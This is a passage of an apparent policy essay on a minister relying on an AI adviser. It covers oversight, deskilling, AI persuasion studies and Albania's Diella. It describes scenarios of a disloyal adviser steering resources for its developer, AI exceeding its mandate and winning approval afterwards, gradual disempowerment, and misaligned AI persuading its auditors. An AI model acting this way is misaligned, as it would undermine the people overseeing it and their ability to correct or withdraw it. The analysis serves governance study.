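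Rost has superintelligence in mind, but a ministry could cause a similar failure with much weaker software. Suppose the ministry's forecasters, the national auditors and parliament's health committee each have an even chance of catching a serious fault in the winter allocation. If they work independently, all three will miss it one time in eight. If they have all come to rely on the adviser's own data and analysis, they will tend to miss the same faults, and in the worst case all three will miss half of them, though the government would still appear to have three checks. Rost suggests that several AI systems with different objectives might check one another, but this would help only if they made different mistakes.

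### Power over people and power to do things

It is only partly true that the minister loses power as the adviser gains it. In *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, the philosopher Adam Bales distinguishes two kinds of power. Power over someone is the ability to get her to do what she otherwise would not. Power to do things is the ability to take a broad range of actions, such as those that contribute to a flourishing life.

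One person can gain power to do things without anyone else losing power. A researcher who cures cancer gains wealth and opportunities, and her patients gain too. Illegitimate power over someone, which Bales calls domination, always disempowers that person. But some power over people is legitimate. Bales borrows the example of an honourable basketball coach, who decides how the team trains and who plays where, with the players' consent and for their benefit. It would be odd to say that this coach disempowers them.

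Bales writes about AI systems that seize power, which the minister's adviser has not done, but his distinction still shows how the minister could gain and lose at once. The adviser increases her power to get patients treated. It also leads her to sign allocations she would not have drawn up herself, which gives it something like the coach's power over the players. As long as she agrees to this and the hospitals do better, it is hard to see what she has to complain about.

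However, the coach's players could leave and still play basketball. The adviser lets the minister do more than her predecessors could, but only while somebody else keeps the software running. If the ministry could no longer plan a winter without the adviser, that person would have power over her.

Bales describes another loss that can occur without coercion. He calls humanity disenfranchised to the extent that humans lack influence over how civilisation develops. If every minister in every country signed whatever an AI adviser proposed, patients might live longer and no minister would have obeyed an order, but people would decide very little. Bales does not count it as disenfranchisement if AI systems steer civilisation indirectly, by shaping what people believe and want, but he thinks this raises similar issues.

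### Three ways to follow the adviser

Whether the minister can stop following the adviser depends on how she follows it. She might decide each case on its merits, adopt a policy of following it, or have a legal duty to follow it.

| Arrangement | Who can withdraw | What they must know | What they must be able to do | What they must be able to afford |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Case by case | The minister, each time | What is wrong with this recommendation | Produce another allocation before the deadline | Time to check, and the blame if her own plan fails |
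| Standing policy | The minister, at any time | Whether the adviser still does better than her officials overall | Run a whole winter without it | Worse winters while officials relearn the work |
| Binding rule | Parliament | Whether the law still does what it was for | Repeal it, and hand over to a ministry that can cope | Whatever goes wrong before the repeal takes effect |

#### Deciding case by case

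Leaders who use AI today mostly say they use it this way. Sweden's prime minister, Ulf Kristersson, said in 2025 that he often asked AI tools for a second opinion. If the minister works this way, she faces no formal barrier to withdrawing, because she only has to not sign.

It requires the most knowledge from her, however. She has to spot what is wrong with a particular allocation, which gets harder as the adviser improves and its mistakes become rarer and subtler. She also needs an alternative by the deadline. If an official objects in late November but has no other plan, she still has no way to refuse. If she never refuses, her case-by-case decisions will become a standing policy of accepting the adviser's allocations, which nobody chose.

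#### A standing policy of following

The minister might instead announce that she will adopt the adviser's allocations until further notice. In Hobbes's terms this is still counsel, because she has made no covenant and can end the policy tomorrow. She no longer has to judge each allocation, but she does have to know whether the adviser still does better on average than her officials. She can check this by leaving one region in ten to them each winter, as long as the developer tells her whenever it changes the model.

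It is hard for leaders to stay able to dismiss an AI adviser without making things worse. Suppose a loyal adviser's plan would treat 1,000 more patients each winter than a plan by officials who are in practice, and 3,000 more than a plan by officials who are out of practice. The minister then learns that the developer has been steering beds to hospitals that buy its scanners, so the adviser's plan treats 1,500 fewer patients each winter than a loyal adviser's would. If her officials are in practice, she should dismiss the adviser, and 500 more patients will be treated next winter. If they are out of practice, dismissing it would mean that 1,500 fewer patients are treated next winter.

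If the officials needed two winters to recover their skill, the hospitals would treat 3,000 fewer patients over those winters than if the minister had kept the adviser. They would then treat 500 more each winter, so making up the loss would take another six winters, and few ministers stay in office that long. She might therefore reasonably keep an adviser she knew was disloyal. A developer who understood this could serve its own interests with little fear of losing the contract.

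The minister's freedom to leave therefore depends less on the policy's terms than on how good her best alternative is. Paying officials to make their own plans, even if the ministry never uses them, limits how badly the adviser or its developer can behave before she would do better without them.

#### A binding rule

If parliament requires the minister to adopt the AI's allocations, the advice becomes a command from parliament. She can no longer stop following it, though parliament can repeal the law. Members of parliament need to know whether the law is working, and repeal achieves little if the ministry can no longer make the allocations itself. Repeal is also slow, so a fault that appeared in December might still be sending patients to the wrong hospitals in March.

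Parliament could limit the damage by setting an expiry date. Roman dictators, who were appointed in emergencies, held their powers for six months at most. Rost mentions Cincinnatus, who took the office in 458 BC, ended the military crisis in sixteen days and resigned. He also notes that modern emergency powers have often outlasted their emergencies. An expiry date might work better if the law required the ministry to show, before each renewal, that it could manage a winter without the adviser.

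Rost describes how parliament could lose control without making any decision that looked unreasonable. It lets the adviser allocate hospital beds because the adviser does it better. When that goes well, it hands over staffing, then ambulances, then the health budget. A majority approves each step without ever voting to let the adviser run the health service. Crises speed this up, because a system that helps by exceeding its mandate is likely to get approval afterwards.

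A binding rule appears to give up the most control, but unlike the other two arrangements, it is visible to everyone. Citizens know that parliament has handed over the decision, and the opposition can campaign to take it back. When the minister rules on each case, she is always officially the one who decides, even if she has not changed an allocation in eight years.

### What makes it harder to stop

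#### Loss of skill

All three arrangements depend on people who can still do the work. The best evidence on how quickly they might lose that ability comes from doctors who look for growths in the bowel. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied four Polish clinics that introduced an AI system for spotting polyps in late 2021. After that, the date of each examination determined whether the doctor had the system's help. The study compared examinations done without AI in the three months before the system was introduced with those done without it in the three months after.

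Before the clinics had the system, doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4 percent of unaided examinations. Afterwards, they found one in 22.4 percent of unaided examinations. Each of the 19 doctors had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, and they averaged over 27 years of experience.

The study was observational, so something else may have caused the fall. The later patients were slightly younger and more of them were men, and both age and sex affect how often doctors find adenomas. The fall remained after the researchers adjusted for these differences. They found no significant change in the number of advanced adenomas per examination or in the number of cancers. According to a release on Scimex, a science news site, results from experienced doctors may not hold for others. It is also unclear from the figures whether the doctors lost skill or paid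 less attention on days without the system. The difference would matter little at first to a minister who has just switched off her adviser, but lost attention would presumably return faster than lost skill.

The fall appeared within months, even though the doctors were still practising, since nearly half of the examinations the researchers counted after the introduction were unaided. So having the minister's officials plan some regions by themselves may not be enough to keep them good at it, unless they also find out how their plans compare.

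The loss can also cancel much of the benefit. Budzyń and colleagues cite an analysis of 20 randomised trials in which AI raised the detection rate by 8.1 points. If the Polish doctors gained that much, they would find adenomas in about 36.5 percent of aided examinations. If half of all examinations were aided, the average would be about 29.5 percent, only a point above where they started. This calculation mixes different studies, so it is only a rough guide, but it suggests that an institution that uses AI part of the time can lose most of what it gains. That would push it towards using AI all the time and make stopping even harder.

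#### Persuasion

The minister would also have to want to stop, and the adviser may influence that. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared how well AI systems and skilled humans change people's minds. Participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a persuader, and rated it again. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the topics, spent about eight paid hours preparing, and competed for prizes of up to £1,000.

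The debaters moved people 8.3 points further than an unrelated chat did, and the AI systems moved them another 4.6 points. Among people who began by opposing the proposal, 48 percent supported it after talking to an AI, compared with between 24 and 34 percent after talking to the groups of humans. The researchers then let 43 of the debaters study the AI that had outperformed them, including what it would have said at any point in their conversations. The debaters improved slightly at most, and the AI remained more persuasive. In another experiment, the AI raised more than three times as much money for charity as professional canvassers did.

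Hobbes thought that a lone listener is safer from this kind of pressure than a crowd, because she can interrupt and examine the speaker's reasons. The people in these experiments were alone with the persuader and could answer back, but the AI still shifted their views. It seems to have done so mainly by supplying more information faster. The debaters' replies averaged 54 words and took about a minute and a half to write, while the AI's averaged 294 words and arrived almost at once. When the researchers limited the AI's replies to human length and speed, it did no better than the debaters who had studied it.

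These results may not apply to ministers. The participants were members of the public in short text conversations about policies for which they bore no responsibility, whereas a minister has officials, time and something to lose. The experiments also measured how much people changed their views, not whether those views became more accurate, and a minister may want an adviser that persuades her with relevant facts. But the AI systems argued for whichever position the researchers had assigned, so a person who found their case convincing had learned little about whether the system would have recommended that position on the merits.

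The danger to the minister is greatest when she is deciding whether to keep the adviser. Hackenburg and colleagues mention that misaligned AI systems could use persuasion on the people who audit them. If she asks the adviser whether she still needs it, she may learn very little from its answer, however well argued. She would do better to leave it out of that decision, much as a government would not let a contractor review its own contract. For ordinary allocations, she could limit the adviser's case to one page, though a shorter case may leave out facts she needs.

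Officials' loss of skill and the AI's power to persuade them probably reinforce each other. In the experiments, the AI's lead over human persuaders was somewhat smaller among people who already knew more about the issue. If officials know less about beds each year because the adviser handles them, they may also become easier to convince that it should keep handling them.

### Albania's AI minister

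Albania has put an AI system in its cabinet, at least in name. In September 2025 its prime minister, Edi Rama, announced that the system, Diella, would be minister for public procurement, and promised tenders free of corruption. Diella had started earlier that year as a virtual assistant on the government's website, helping people obtain official documents.

Diella's title of minister is a poor guide to who decides. The president's decree on the new government made Prime Minister Rama responsible for setting up and running the virtual minister. In law, then, Diella is closer to software he operates than to a colleague. When Rama announced the appointment, the government did not explain how humans would oversee Diella.

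Whether Diella rules over procurement would depend on the same things as in the hospital case. For officials to remain in charge, they would need to be able to reject its ranking of bids and run a tender without it, and a losing company would need a person who could re-examine the decision. If officials simply signed each ranking, the software would determine who wins public contracts, even if the law held Rama responsible.

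The hospital minister doesn't control her adviser's design, but another leader might. Whoever writes Diella's instructions decides what counts as a good bid. If the prime minister's staff could change those instructions without telling anyone, Rama would have more power over tenders than he had before, and parliament would be left questioning a minister that cannot answer for him.
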